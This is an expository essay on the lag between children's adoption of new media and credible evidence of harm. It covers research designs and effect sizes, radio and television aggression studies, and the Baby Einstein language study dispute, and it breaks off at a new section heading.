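# How Long It Takes to Find Out Whether a New Technology Harms Children: Television, Games, Social Media and AI Companions

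## How the delay is measured and what counts as evidence

Children tend to take up new media faster than researchers can work out how those media affect them. Radio, television, video games and social media each spread to most young people in rich countries and caused public worry about children's health or behaviour, and scientists had to find out afterwards whether the worry was justified. AI companions, conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance, emotional support or play, now raise the same question. The delay matters because parents, schools and legislators have to decide what to do before researchers have an answer, so they may leave a real harm alone for years or restrict something harmless.

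Radio is a convenient small example because the episode is over. About 60,000 American households had a radio set in 1922, and 28.5 million did in 1940, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, which many took in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She reported that children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, in worse general health, and more disturbed in their eating and sleep. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) retells the study and notes that concern about radio has since practically disappeared. Research did not end that concern. *Chills and thrills* (Dennis, 1998) examined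 periodicals from the 1930s and 1940s and found a loud public controversy, very little research and not much interest among psychologists.

### The five dates

Five dates describe the course of a case like this. The lag runs from wide adoption to the first credible causal evidence.

| Date | What it marks | Radio in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | About half of the age group, or of its households, use the technology | 1930–31 |
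| First public alarm | Parents, officials or the press publicly treat it as a danger to children | 1935 at the latest |
| First study | A researcher publishes data on children who use it | 1941 at the latest |
| First credible causal evidence | More than one team has results from designs that can separate the technology's effect from other causes | None |
| Acceptance | A scientific body, health authority, court or legislature recognises an effect | No clear date |

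Each of these involves a judgement, even adoption, which looks like simple counting. APM Reports (2014) puts radio ownership at just over 40% of American households in 1930 and 83% a decade later. The April 1930 census counted 12 million households with a set, so half of all households would have been about 15 million. The Census Bureau's series passes that figure between mid-1930 and mid-1931. But ownership varied widely within the country. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, half of urban families already owned a set in 1930, compared with only 21% of farm families, and the share was 63% in New Jersey and 5% in Mississippi.

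Counting sets gives a different adoption curve from counting homes. Caldwell's *Statistics of Radio* (1939) estimated that 400,000 sets were in use in 1922, including home-built ones, and 40.8 million at the start of 1939. Of the 1939 total, 7.5 million were extra sets in homes that already had one and 5.8 million were in cars. Orben's figure of 6,000 American radios in 1922 is far below the counts of both sets and homes and is probably a slip. For personal devices, the date of adoption depends more on the age group than on the household. In the UK, 69% of 12–15-year-olds but only 24% of 8–11-year-olds had their own smartphone in 2015. The younger group had reached 61% by 2024, according to the *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), which 14 academics prepared for the British government.

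Alarm is harder to date, because someone has to decide when private complaints became public. Time's *Mothers v. Curdlers* describes a group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, who declared that children's programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar" and took their case to Teachers College at Columbia University. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America complained that no lock would keep radio out of the home. Either might count as the first alarm, and an older newspaper report could replace both. The first study is also hard to date. Preston's study combined radio with film, and the Scarsdale mothers had already polled their children on which programmes they liked and found that they wanted thrillers, which is a kind of data.

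Acceptance can come without good evidence. In a speech covered by Time's *Crime Reporter*, Wayne Coy, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, cited a survey of more than 300 paediatricians, sociologists, neuropsychiatrists and psychologists, 90% of whom said crime programmes had a bad psychological effect on children. Yet the experts whom Dennis found in the popular press of the 1930s and 1940s mostly said thrillers were harmless and perhaps even good for most listeners. Both groups were giving opinions based on hardly any research. A date of acceptance therefore records when an institution made a decision, which may be before or after good evidence appeared, if any ever did.

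The lag ends when a sound body of trials finds either harm or no effect. The word "lag" can mislead, because it suggests that the harm was there all along and science was slow to find it. But if only a finding of harm could end the lag, every harmless technology would have an endless one. For radio, no such evidence arrived in either direction. People stopped worrying about it and turned to the next medium, a pattern Orben calls a cycle of technology panics, and it is still unknown whether Preston had noticed something real.

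### What each research design can show

A researcher running a cross-sectional survey might ask 1,000 twelve-year-olds on a single day about their daily screen hours and their mood, and find that those with more hours report lower mood. Such a survey is quick and cheap, and it can show how common a problem is, but it cannot show why screen hours and mood are related. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), the summary of the British feasibility study, lists three explanations for the same pattern in adolescents' social media use. Social media use may lower mood. Low mood may lead to social media use (reverse causation), as when a boy who has fallen out with his friends stays in with his tablet. Or some other factor, such as family circumstances or genes, may affect both (confounding).

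Confounding can produce an entire correlation. Suppose half of the twelve-year-olds in a study live in homes where a parent has lost a job. They average five hours of screen time and rate their mood at 5 out of 10. The other half average three hours and rate their mood at 7. Within each half, screen time and mood are unrelated. In the whole group, heavy users are still plainly unhappier, although taking away every screen would change nobody's mood. A researcher can correct for this only if they asked about the parents' jobs.

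A longitudinal study follows the same children over months or years, so it can show which change came first. If screen time in January predicts mood in June among children whose mood was equal in January, reverse causation becomes less likely. Confounding is still possible. If a child's parents begin to separate in December, the child may have more screen time right away and a lower mood by summer, and the data would look the same as if screen time had lowered the child's mood. This is why the British summary says longitudinal studies can show the sequence of events but not, by themselves, the cause.

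Within-person analysis uses the same kind of repeated data but compares each child only with the same child at other times. It can test, for example, whether a girl's mood is lower in the weeks when she uses screens more than she usually does. Genes, temperament and most of family background can't explain such a difference, since they are the same in both weeks. Things that change from week to week, such as exams, illness or a quarrel, could still explain it, and low mood could lead to more screen use rather than result from it. A comparison of one week with the next would also miss the harm if years of heavy use slowly lowered a child's mood in every week.

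Researchers want to know how the same child would have felt without the screens, but nobody can observe that. The closest they can get is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which children halve their screen time and which carry on as before. With enough children, the two groups start out alike, even in ways the researchers never thought of. Random assignment also means that the children's mood can't have determined which group they were in.

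Trials can also mislead, because children know which group they are in and may report the mood they think the researchers expect. Some don't stick to their assigned use. A girl who gives up a messaging app while all her friends keep it is also left out of their conversations, which would not happen if her whole school gave it up together. And researchers cannot ethically assign toddlers to ten years of heavy use. Trials are therefore much better suited to measuring how a few weeks of reduced use affects children who already have the habit than how growing up with a technology affects them.

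Researchers can sometimes learn more from natural experiments, in which some places or groups get a technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and the two can be compared. If the reasons are related to the outcome, the comparison can mislead. In 1930, hardly anyone in Mississippi had a radio, but the state was also poorer and more rural than New Jersey, and poverty itself affects children's health, so comparing children in the two states would not have isolated the effect of radio. Two similar towns, one inside a transmitter's range and one just outside it, would make a far better pair.

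Pairs of similar places with and without a technology disappear as it spreads. Schramm (1961), in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, could find no suitable American town still without television and went to Canada to compare a town that had it with one that did not. Parents can now create new differences by deliberately delaying their children's access. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (2026) evaluates Smartphone Free Childhood, a British movement founded in February 2024 that encourages parents to hold off smartphones until age 14 and that had over 165,000 parents in more than 15,600 schools by early 2026. Parents who join such a movement probably differ from parents who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be confounded. An evaluation needs a source of difference in smartphone use that is unrelated to how the children were already doing.

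The *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* rated the main options for producing causal evidence within two to three years. It rated trials and natural experiments "high" and the analysis of existing observational data "medium". It also rated large trials high on cost and ethical concern, while natural experiments depend on a suitable event happening somewhere with good data. Where neither is possible, researchers often judge the body of observational work by nine viewpoints that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. These include the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether a larger dose brings a larger effect.

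The dose test suits cigarettes, which deliver much the same chemicals each time, but it suits screens badly because an hour on a phone may be homework, a call to a grandmother or a stream of posts about self-harm. The lack of a clear dose-response curve for screen hours is therefore only weak evidence of safety. The recorded hours are also often wrong, because most studies ask people to estimate their own use and people tend to overestimate it. In one review that the feasibility study cites, only 5 of 235 measures of social media use drew on logged data rather than self-reports. Random errors in these estimates make a real association look smaller. If unhappy children overestimate more than happy ones, the error makes the association look larger or creates one that doesn't exist.

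### Four ways to state the size of an effect

Suppose the twelve-year-olds are split into two equal groups, heavy and light users, and the heavy users' mood averages 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much children's moods vary anyway, so statisticians divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread. If the standard deviation within each group is 2 points, the standardised difference, d, is 0.2.

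The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two things go together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. For these two halves, r is about −0.10. Squaring it gives the variance explained, 0.01, which means that heavy or light use is associated with 1% of the variation in mood between children.

Relative risk compares how common an outcome is in two groups. Say that 5% of the light users have a mood low enough to count as a clinical problem. If moods follow the usual bell curve, the same shift of 0.4 points puts about 7.4% of the heavy users below that line, so the relative risk is about 1.5.

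A d of 0.2, an r of −0.10, 1% of variance and a 50% higher risk can all describe the same gap between two groups of children. Readers who see only the variance figure will probably dismiss the gap, while those who see only the risk figure may be alarmed. One of the main arguments about social media is whether effects of this size matter. Figures like these also don't show what caused the gap. A survey and a trial can both produce a d of 0.2, but only the trial's result estimates what would happen if children changed their habits.

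### Why developmental effects take longer to find than injuries

If a toy breaks and a child chokes on a part, a doctor can see what happened. The injury follows within minutes of the exposure, and children without the toy rarely choke on that part, so a few reports are enough to justify a recall. Doctors can rarely identify a developmental effect, meaning a lasting change in how a child's language, thinking, emotions or relationships develop, from a single case, because many children who never used the technology also talk late or become depressed. A doctor can be certain that a boy is depressed and still be unable to tell from the examination whether he would have been depressed without the technology.

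Researchers can find the answer only by comparing large groups. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 400 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, and nearly 1,600 in each for the same chance of detecting the rise in clinical problems from 5% to 7.4%. Those figures assume no child drops out and everyone does as asked.

Mental health and wellbeing change slowly and under many influences, as the feasibility study points out, and an effect of something a child did at two may not show until school age. A study that waits for such an effect has to keep families enrolled for years, while other things happen to them. Even a shorter study may take four years or longer, because funding can take more than a year to secure, and contracts, ethical approval, data collection and publication follow. By comparison, TikTok took two years to pass 15 million users in the UK.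 The product also changes during the research, so the results may describe a version children no longer use.

Radio had a cruder form of this problem. According to Dennis, psychologists first put serious effort into studying media violence in the early 1960s. By then, a child who was ten when Preston published her paper had turned thirty, and the psychologists were studying television instead of radio.

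## Television and aggression

Television spread through American homes even faster than radio had. Nielsen, the ratings company, put the share of households with a set at 9.0% in 1950, 64.5% in 1955 and 87.1% in 1960, according to National Media Spots' *National Television Penetration Trends*. Census figures in *Time* are slightly higher, at 12% in 1950 and 88% in 1960. The share passed half between mid-1953, when the U.S. Census Bureau put the number of homes with television at 20.4 million, and mid-1954, when 26 million of roughly 47 million households had one.

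Politicians were worried before then. A House of Representatives subcommittee held hearings on radio and television programmes in 1952, and the Senate followed with hearings in 1954. *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2003) calls the Senate hearings the Kefauver hearings, after Senator Estes Kefauver.

Researchers also began studying television early. In 1950 and 1951 Eleanor Maccoby surveyed 622 children in Boston and matched those with and without television by age, sex and social class. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, summarise her finding that children with a set at home had bedtimes nearly thirty minutes later than the others and did less active play and less homework. Parents could learn from this what television displaced, but not whether it made children aggressive.

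The first large study to address aggression was the British *Television and the Child* (1958), by Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince. They matched children whose families had a television with similar children whose families didn't, and in Norwich they tested children before and after television reached the city. Orben notes that they found no increase in aggression. Schramm, Lyle and Parker compared two Canadian towns in 1959 and concluded in 1961 that for most children most television was "probably neither harmful nor particularly beneficial". Both teams had a comparison group, but the children had watched for only a few years, and matching on class and intelligence can't remove every difference between families that bought a set early and families that waited.

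### Experiments with filmed violence

In the early 1960s psychologists began to test in the laboratory whether watching violence made children more aggressive. The best-known experiments are those of Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross at Stanford University. In 1963 they reported on 96 nursery-school children in four equal groups. One group watched an adult punch, kick and hammer an inflatable doll, another saw this on film, and a third saw an adult dressed as a cartoon cat do it on a television screen. The fourth group saw none of these. An experimenter then annoyed each child by taking away some attractive toys, and observers counted the child's aggressive acts during 20 minutes in a room with a similar doll. The average scores were 83 for the live adult, 92 for the film, 99 for the cartoon figure and 54 for the fourth group.

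The children had clearly learned from the screen, and many copied the adult's exact movements. It is less clear whether they had become more aggressive, because an inflatable doll is made to be hit, nobody got hurt, and an adult had just shown them what to do with it.

Later experimenters watched what children did to each other. Josephson (1987), as described by Anderson and colleagues, showed 396 boys aged seven to nine a violent or a non-violent film before a game of floor hockey. Boys who were already aggressive attacked other players most when they had seen the violent film and the referee carried a walkie-talkie like one in it. In Belgium, Leyens and colleagues (1975) studied four cottages in a home for delinquent boys, showing violent films in two and non-violent films in the other two on five successive nights. The boys hit, slapped and kicked their housemates more in the cottages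 that showed violent films. But there were only four cottages, and boys who live together provoke each other, so a single quarrel could have raised the count for a whole cottage.

Paik and Comstock (1994) pooled 217 studies of television and film violence. In randomised experiments, they found an average correlation of .38 between seeing violence and acting aggressively. The correlation was smaller for outcomes closer to what parents and legislators fear, at .32 for physical violence against a person and .13 for criminal violence. Nearly all of these experiments measured behaviour within minutes or days, so they can't show that a child who watches violence for years grows up more violent.

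### The Surgeon General's committee

In March 1969 Senator John Pastore asked the government to find out whether televised violence caused antisocial behaviour, especially in children. He wanted the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, to appoint a committee like the one that had reported on smoking a few years earlier. *Television and Growing Up* (1972), the report of the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior, describes how the Surgeon General chose the members. He sent a list of 40 experts to the National Association of Broadcasters and the three commercial networks and asked them to name anyone they considered unsuitable for an impartial investigation. The association and two of the networks named seven people, including Bandura. Eleven of the committee's twelve members came from the remaining 33. One member worked for NBC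 and another for CBS.

Most members didn't know about this procedure when they joined. In the report they called it a serious error and said that no group should have been able to veto candidates.

The committee had a million dollars for new research, which paid for 23 projects in about two years. Most of the survey correlations between aggression and watching violence lay between zero and .20, and a few reached .30. In the experiments some children became more aggressive, but the committee could not say that most did. It concluded that there was a "preliminary and tentative indication of a causal relation", but only for children already inclined to aggression and only in some settings.

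Jesse Steinfeld, by then the Surgeon General, was much firmer before Congress the same year, citing an "overwhelming consensus" that televised violence harmed "certain members of our society". Like the committee, he limited the claim to some viewers, but he dropped the word "tentative". Because the networks had a veto, their influence can't be ruled out as a reason for the committee's caution. But the correlations it reported were not unusually low. Paik and Comstock later found an average correlation of .19 across surveys, close to what the committee had reported.

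### Following children into adulthood

One study available to the committee had followed children for ten years. Leonard Eron and his colleagues began in 1960 with 856 eight-year-olds in Columbia County, New York. They asked the children which classmates pushed, shoved or told lies to get others into trouble, and they recorded how violent each child's favourite programmes were. Among the 184 boys they could follow to about age 18, the correlation between violent viewing at eight and aggression ten years later was .31, so viewing statistically accounted for about 10% of the variance in aggression. The correlation stayed above .25 after they allowed for the boys' aggression at eight, IQ, family social position and parents' behaviour. Aggressive eight-year-olds did not watch more violence at 18, which counts against the explanation that aggression led to violent viewing. However, they found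 no relation among girls, and it is hard to see why television would affect only boys.

NBC paid for a rival study, in which Milavsky and colleagues (1982) questioned children aged 7 to 16 in two Midwestern cities up to five times between 1970 and 1973. They tested whether earlier viewing predicted later aggression over 15 intervals. For primary-school boys, 12 of the 15 correlations were positive, but only two were statistically significant. For girls, ten were positive and three were significant. Anderson and colleagues point out that the NBC team excluded a quarter of the boys for giving unreliable answers about their viewing, including many of the most aggressive boys, and that this may have hidden an effect. Their criticism is fair, but keeping the unreliable answers would also have caused errors. The results are consistent with either a very small effect or none.

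L. Rowell Huesmann, who had worked with Eron, began a new study in the late 1970s with children aged 6 to 10. He and his colleagues interviewed 329 of them about 15 years later and reported the results in *Longitudinal Relations Between Children's Exposure to TV Violence* (Huesmann, Moise-Titus and colleagues, 2003). This time childhood viewing predicted adult aggression in both sexes, with correlations of .21 for men and .19 for women. The association looks stronger when expressed as risks. Of the men who had watched the most violence as boys, 42% had pushed, grabbed or shoved their wives or partners, compared with 22% of the other men. The team controlled for parents' education and children's school achievement. They could not control for everything that might make a family both more aggressive and more likely to watch violent programmes, such as genes that parents and children share.

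*Television Viewing and Aggressive Behavior During Adolescence and Adulthood* (Johnson, Cohen and colleagues, 2002) received the longest press coverage. The study followed 707 people over 17 years and recorded how many hours of television they watched, but not whether the programmes were violent. Of those who watched less than an hour a day at age 14, 5.7% later committed an aggressive act such as an assault. The figure was 22.5% for one to three hours and, as Scientific American reported, 28.8% for more than three. The association remained after controlling for earlier aggression, childhood neglect, family income, neighbourhood violence, parental education and psychiatric disorders.

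The Los Angeles Times article *Adolescents' TV Watching Is Linked to Violent Behavior* (2002) led with the finding that moderate viewers were almost four times as likely to become violent as light viewers. But only 88 of the 707 participants watched less than an hour a day, and only five of those 88 (5.7%) became violent. If a few more had, the ratio would have been much lower. Teenagers who watched so little television in the 1980s were also unusual, and their families may have differed from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

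Congress and the medical profession had already concluded that violent television could make children more aggressive. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new television sets to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block violent programmes. A Kaiser Family Foundation survey in 2001 found that only 7% of parents used one. In July 2000 six American health organisations, including the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics, declared that research pointed "overwhelmingly to a causal connection between media violence and aggressive behavior in some children". In 2003 Anderson and colleagues wrote that the scientific debate was "essentially over".

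### Places that got television early or late

By the time the Surgeon General's committee met, 96% of American homes had television, so few children without it remained for comparison. A few places elsewhere still had none. In 1973, Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia began studying a small Canadian town in a valley with poor reception, just before it got its first channel. They called the town Notel and compared it with two similar towns, which they called Unitel (one channel) and Multitel (several channels).

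Observers watched young schoolchildren in the playground before television came to Notel and again two years later. Among the 45 children they followed, physical aggression such as hitting, shoving and biting rose by 160% in Notel and did not change significantly in the other two towns. Williams published the full results in 1986. Bad reception, rather than parents' attitudes, had kept television out of Notel, so this is better evidence than a survey. But the study covered a few dozen children and only one town that gained television, and any other change there during those two years could have affected the result. If television had a lasting effect on aggression, Notel's children should also have started out less aggressive than those in the other towns, who had grown up with it, but the two groups were about equally aggressive.

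Researchers had another chance to study television's effects in 1995, when the South Atlantic island of St Helena received broadcast television for the first time. Tony Charlton and his colleagues had already recorded how the island's children behaved, and they found no general increase in antisocial behaviour over the following years.

A much larger natural experiment had taken place in the United States decades earlier. The Federal Communications Commission authorised commercial television in July 1941, but the war soon stopped the building of stations. The commission issued more than 100 new licences between 1946 and 1948. In September 1948 it found that stations in neighbouring areas were interfering with each other and froze all new licences until April 1952. Cities that already had a station kept it while the others waited. Gentzkow (2006) points out in *Television and Voter Turnout*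 that the first and last cities received television more than ten years apart.

Large, rich cities tended to get television first, so comparing cities with and without it in 1950 would be misleading. Researchers can instead compare how crime changed within each city. If crime jumps in the early cities when television arrives but stays level in the late ones, and then jumps in the late ones when they get television, television is a likely cause. A national recession or change in policing would have affected both groups at the same time.

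Hennigan, Heath and colleagues (1982), in *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States*, used FBI crime figures to compare places where television arrived around 1951 with places where it arrived around 1955. They found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft. Larceny (theft without force or a break-in) rose after television arrived in both groups, in both city and state figures. Crime shows of the time featured far more violence than petty theft, so viewers were probably not copying what they saw. Hennigan's team suggested that constantly seeing goods and comfortable lives on television made poorer viewers feel deprived.

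Woojin Kim later found some support for the first half of that explanation. In a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Television gets you to spend money* (2022), Kim reports that retail sales during the freeze grew 3–4% more in counties with television than in those without it, and that cars accounted for a third of the difference. Television seems to have made people want more goods, but Kim's figures can't show whether it led to theft.

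Hennigan's result is the best evidence against a large immediate effect of television on violence. It is weaker evidence about effects on children, because a five-year-old who first saw television in 1951 would not reach the most crime-prone ages until the 1960s, after the study's comparison had ended. Brandon Centerwall tried to allow for this delay. He observed that homicide rates among white people in the United States and Canada roughly doubled in the decades after television arrived, while the rate among white South Africans, who had no television until the mid-1970s, did not rise. But the countries differed in many other ways, and three national trends are too few to separate television's effect from the effects of those differences. American violence also fell steeply from the early 1990s, as the book chapter *Television Violence* notes, although children continued to watch television.

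Levitt and Dubner returned to the American cities in *SuperFreakonomics* (2009). They reported that each extra year of television in the first 15 years of life was associated with 4% more arrests for property crime and 2% more for violent crime later in life. This design follows children into adulthood, but the book describes the analysis only briefly. Levitt and Dubner also argue that even harmless family shows had the effect, which would mean that violent content was not the cause.

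The most thorough test of lasting effects concerned school performance. In the final version of their paper, published in 2008, Gentzkow and Shapiro used a 1965 survey of American schools that included the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city that got television in 1954, a twelfth-grader had spent all of early childhood without it, while a sixth-grader had always had it. In a city with an early station, both had grown up with television. They could therefore check whether younger pupils did worse, relative to older ones, in the cities that got television late.

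Gentzkow and Shapiro found no evidence that watching television before starting school lowered children's later test scores. They estimated that each additional year of it raised scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 per year. The results were best for children whose mothers had not finished high school, whose families did not mainly speak English at home, or who were not white. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the effect depends on what television replaces, so a child whose parents read aloud every evening could lose more by watching. They warn that their results apply to television in the 1950s and do not cover violence.

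Waiting for the children to grow up explains only part of the four-decade delay in running such a test. The pupils sat their tests in 1965, annual editions of a trade directory listed when each station had opened, and the FBI had been publishing crime figures all along, but nobody combined these records. Thomas Cook, one of Hennigan's co-authors, had helped to set out the method in a textbook only in 1979, and economists did not take much interest in the effects of media until the 2000s. Psychologists were interested earlier, but mostly in violent programmes, and they could use the freeze only to study television as a whole.

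### The comparison with smoking

In 2001 Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson published a chart comparing media violence with well-known health risks. It put the correlation between media violence and aggression at about .31, below that for smoking and lung cancer (about .40) but above those for condom use and HIV and for lead and children's IQ. The American Academy of Pediatrics repeated in 2009 that the association was nearly as strong as the one for smoking, and Cliff found in *Smoke and mirrors* that the claim still appeared in textbooks and opinion pieces in recent years.

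The comparison with smoking rests on a sensible argument that a cause can raise the risk of an outcome most exposed people never experience. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and most viewers of violence never assault anyone. Anderson and colleagues add that small effects matter when nearly everyone is exposed. They cite a trial of aspirin against heart attacks, which doctors stopped early because the benefit was so clear, although aspirin explained only about 0.1% of the variance in heart attacks.

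Correlations for rare diseases depend heavily on whom a researcher counts. Suppose half of a population smokes, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer during their lives. Smoking then multiplies the risk by ten, but the correlation is only about .20. If the researcher counts a single year, in which 10 in 10,000 smokers and 1 in 10,000 non-smokers fall ill, the risk is still ten times as high but the correlation drops to .02. Comparing equal numbers of people who did and did not get lung cancer during their lives raises it to about .47. Bushman and Anderson took their smoking figure from a study of this last kind, a 1950 comparison of lung cancer patients with other patients. Aspirin likewise explained so little variance mainly because heart attacks were rare.

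Cliff objects that the 1950 figure was out of date and quotes a 2025 estimate of .75. A newer correlation doesn't solve the problem, because it too depends on the mix of people in the sample. His stronger objection is that doctors diagnose lung cancer by agreed criteria, while psychologists have measured aggression by noise blasts, servings of hot sauce and pins stuck in a voodoo doll. The .31 for media violence came from Paik and Comstock's broad average, and their figure for criminal violence was less than half that.

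Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, disputed the evidence. In a 2002 book he reviewed the studies individually and judged that fewer than half supported a causal effect. He argued that the violent films in experiments were often more exciting than the films shown to the comparison group, and that an experimenter who shows a violent film may seem to be giving permission to behave badly. The Motion Picture Association of America had paid for his review, which is a reason to check his count but doesn't answer his arguments. Anderson and colleagues mentioned him among the "vocal critics" but referred readers to earlier replies instead of addressing the critiques directly. Counting studies can also mislead, because many small studies can each miss a modest effect that appears when their results are pooled.

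*A History of Panic Over Entertainment Technology* (Ferguson and Faye, 2018) treats the smoking comparison as one of many frightening claims about children and media that deserve doubt. Christopher Ferguson, an American psychologist, had pooled studies of media violence with John Kilburn in 2009. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated a correlation of .08, or less than 1% of the variance. Much of the dispute now concerns whether such a correction is right and whether the remaining correlation is causal.

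### Recent work and the dates

Newer studies have not settled the disagreement. Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna (2009) found that assaults in the United States fell on evenings when violent films drew large audiences, probably because young men were at the cinema instead of drinking. They found no rise in assaults in the following weeks. In New Zealand, Lindsay Robertson and colleagues (2013) followed about 1,000 people from birth and found that each additional hour of television on a weeknight in childhood was associated with about a 30% higher risk of a criminal conviction by early adulthood. In Britain, Alison Parkes and colleagues (2013) studied about 11,000 children and found that watching three hours or more a day at age five predicted an increase of only 0.13 points on a ten-point scale of conduct problems by age seven. Both cohort studies measured hours of viewing rather than violent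 content, and neither could rule out confounding.

Violent scenes can probably make some children more aggressive for a short time. A large effect on violent crime looks unlikely. A small lasting effect on ordinary aggression is possible and consistent with the follow-up studies, but studies that deal well with confounding have not confirmed it in more than one place.

| Date | Television and aggression in the United States |
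|---|---|
| Wide adoption | 1953–54 |
| First public alarm | 1952 at the latest |
| First study | 1951 at the latest for children's use of time; 1958 for aggression, in Britain |
| First credible causal evidence | 1960s for short-term aggression; none yet for a lasting effect |
| Acceptance | 1972, tentatively; 1996 in law; 2000 by health organisations |

It therefore took about ten years to find out whether television affects aggression in the short term, and after more than seventy years the question of lasting effects is still unsettled. Psychologists have meanwhile applied the same methods to violent video games, and they are having many of the same disputes.

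## Baby videos and screens for toddlers

Most of the children in the studies of television and aggression were at least old enough for nursery school. In the late 1990s companies began selling videos for babies, and parents bought them hoping to give their children an early start. The best-known brand, Baby Einstein, released its first video in 1997. William Clark and Julie Aigner-Clark founded the company in 1996 and sold it to Disney in 2001, according to PR Newswire's *Co-Founder of Baby Einstein Files Open-Records Complaint*. By 2005 the brand had sold more than $200 million worth of products, according to Robb, Richert and Wartella (2009), in *Just a Talking Book*. About three-quarters of the 100 best-selling infant videos on Amazon made educational claims that year.

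In August 1999 the American Academy of Pediatrics, which represented 55,000 doctors, told its members to urge parents to avoid television for children under two. The Academy argued that research on early brain development showed how much babies need direct interaction with their parents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No TV for Kids Under Age 2, Doctors Say* (1999). That research was about interaction, and the Academy inferred that television would interfere with it. It had little direct evidence on babies who watched television. A few studies from the 1970s and 1980s had linked television with slower language development, but nobody had yet studied baby videos.

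The advice didn't keep most babies away from screens. The American Academy of Pediatrics repeated the recommendation in *Media Use by Children Younger Than 2 Years* (2011), citing a survey in which 90% of parents said their under-twos watched some form of electronic media. Only 15% of parents said their paediatrician discussed media use with them.

### The 2007 study and the dispute with Disney

The first study of baby videos and language came ten years after the first Baby Einstein video. *Associations between Media Viewing and Language Development in Children Under Age 2* (Zimmerman, Christakis and Meltzoff, 2007) reports a telephone survey of 1,008 parents in Washington State and Minnesota in February 2006. The researchers asked how long each child watched various kinds of programme and measured language with the short form of the Communicative Development Inventory, a standard checklist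 on which parents mark the words their child knows. They converted the scores to percentiles for age and sex, so 50 was average. The main analysis covered 384 infants aged 8 to 16 months and 345 toddlers aged 17 to 24 months.

Among the infants, each daily hour of baby videos was associated with a score 17 percentile points lower (95% confidence interval 8 to 26), or about six to eight fewer of the 90 words on the list. This is a large difference, roughly 0.6 standard deviations. But the average infant watched baby videos for only nine minutes a day, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 points. Baby videos had no significant association with the toddlers' scores, and no other kind of programme had one at either age.

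The team offered three explanations. Parents worried about a child's slow speech might buy the videos to help, which would be reverse causation. Busy or distracted parents might use the videos as a babysitter and also talk less to the child. Or the videos might slow language development, perhaps by displacing conversation. The team acknowledged that its data could not distinguish between these explanations.

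The university was less careful in its press release. It advised parents to limit videos "such as 'Baby Einstein' and 'Brainy Baby'" if they wanted to help their infants learn language, and said overusing such videos might slow infants' vocabulary growth. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Baby Buttafuocos?* (2007) collected the headlines that followed, including "Educational DVDs 'slow infant learning'" in New Scientist.

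On 13 August 2007 Robert Iger, Disney's chief executive, demanded a retraction. In his letter, reprinted in full in the Consumerist's *Walt Disney Demands Retraction From University of Washington* (2007), he objected that the researchers had asked about baby videos as a category and had no data on Baby Einstein itself. He also pointed out that infants who watched nothing had lower scores too, so by the release's logic parents should make sure their babies watched television. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is a problem for the study because not watching is unlikely to harm a baby's vocabulary. The lower scores may instead have come from unmeasured differences between families.

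Mark Emmert, the university's president, rejected Disney's complaints three days later. In Emmert (2007), *UW president rejects Disney complaints*, he defended the paper by saying that it reported an association and did not claim to establish a cause. This was true, but advice to limit the videos makes sense only if they might do harm. By 2009 the university had stopped distinguishing association from cause. In its article *Disney offers refunds for Baby Einstein products* (University of Washington, 2009), it said its researchers had shown that the DVDs "were actually detrimental".

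Disney offered to refund $15.99 a disc for up to four discs per household, if they were bought between June 2004 and September 2009. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, an advocacy group that had threatened Disney with a class action, publicised the offer as a victory. Disney called that a publicity stunt and said it was just applying its standard money-back policy. The refunds are therefore little evidence of whether the videos did harm, and the group had mainly complained that the videos weren't educational.

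Clark, who no longer had a financial stake in the company, went to court to get the study's data. In 2011 the university agreed to give him the data and pay him $175,000 but stood by the study, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Baby Einstein creators question research again* (2011).

Christopher Ferguson and Brent Donnellan published a reanalysis in 2014. Ferguson had earlier challenged the estimates for media violence. They measured vocabulary by the number of words instead of percentiles, used different control variables and replaced viewing time with its square root. They found no consistent association between baby videos and vocabulary.

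Zimmerman (2014) replied in *Where's the Beef?* that these choices could hide a real effect. His best argument is that a simple correction for age can fail to remove all of its influence, because older babies both watch more and know more words, and vocabulary does not grow in a straight line. The remaining influence can make the videos look better than they are. He also argued, less convincingly, that taking the square root of viewing time introduced measurement error, but doing so only assumes that each extra hour matters less than the one before. The highest viewing times in the data were about four hours a day, against an average of under ten minutes, so a few heavy viewers could have strongly influenced the original result. Zimmerman agreed that parents could not learn from either article whether the videos would help or hurt their child.

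### Testing whether babies learn from the videos

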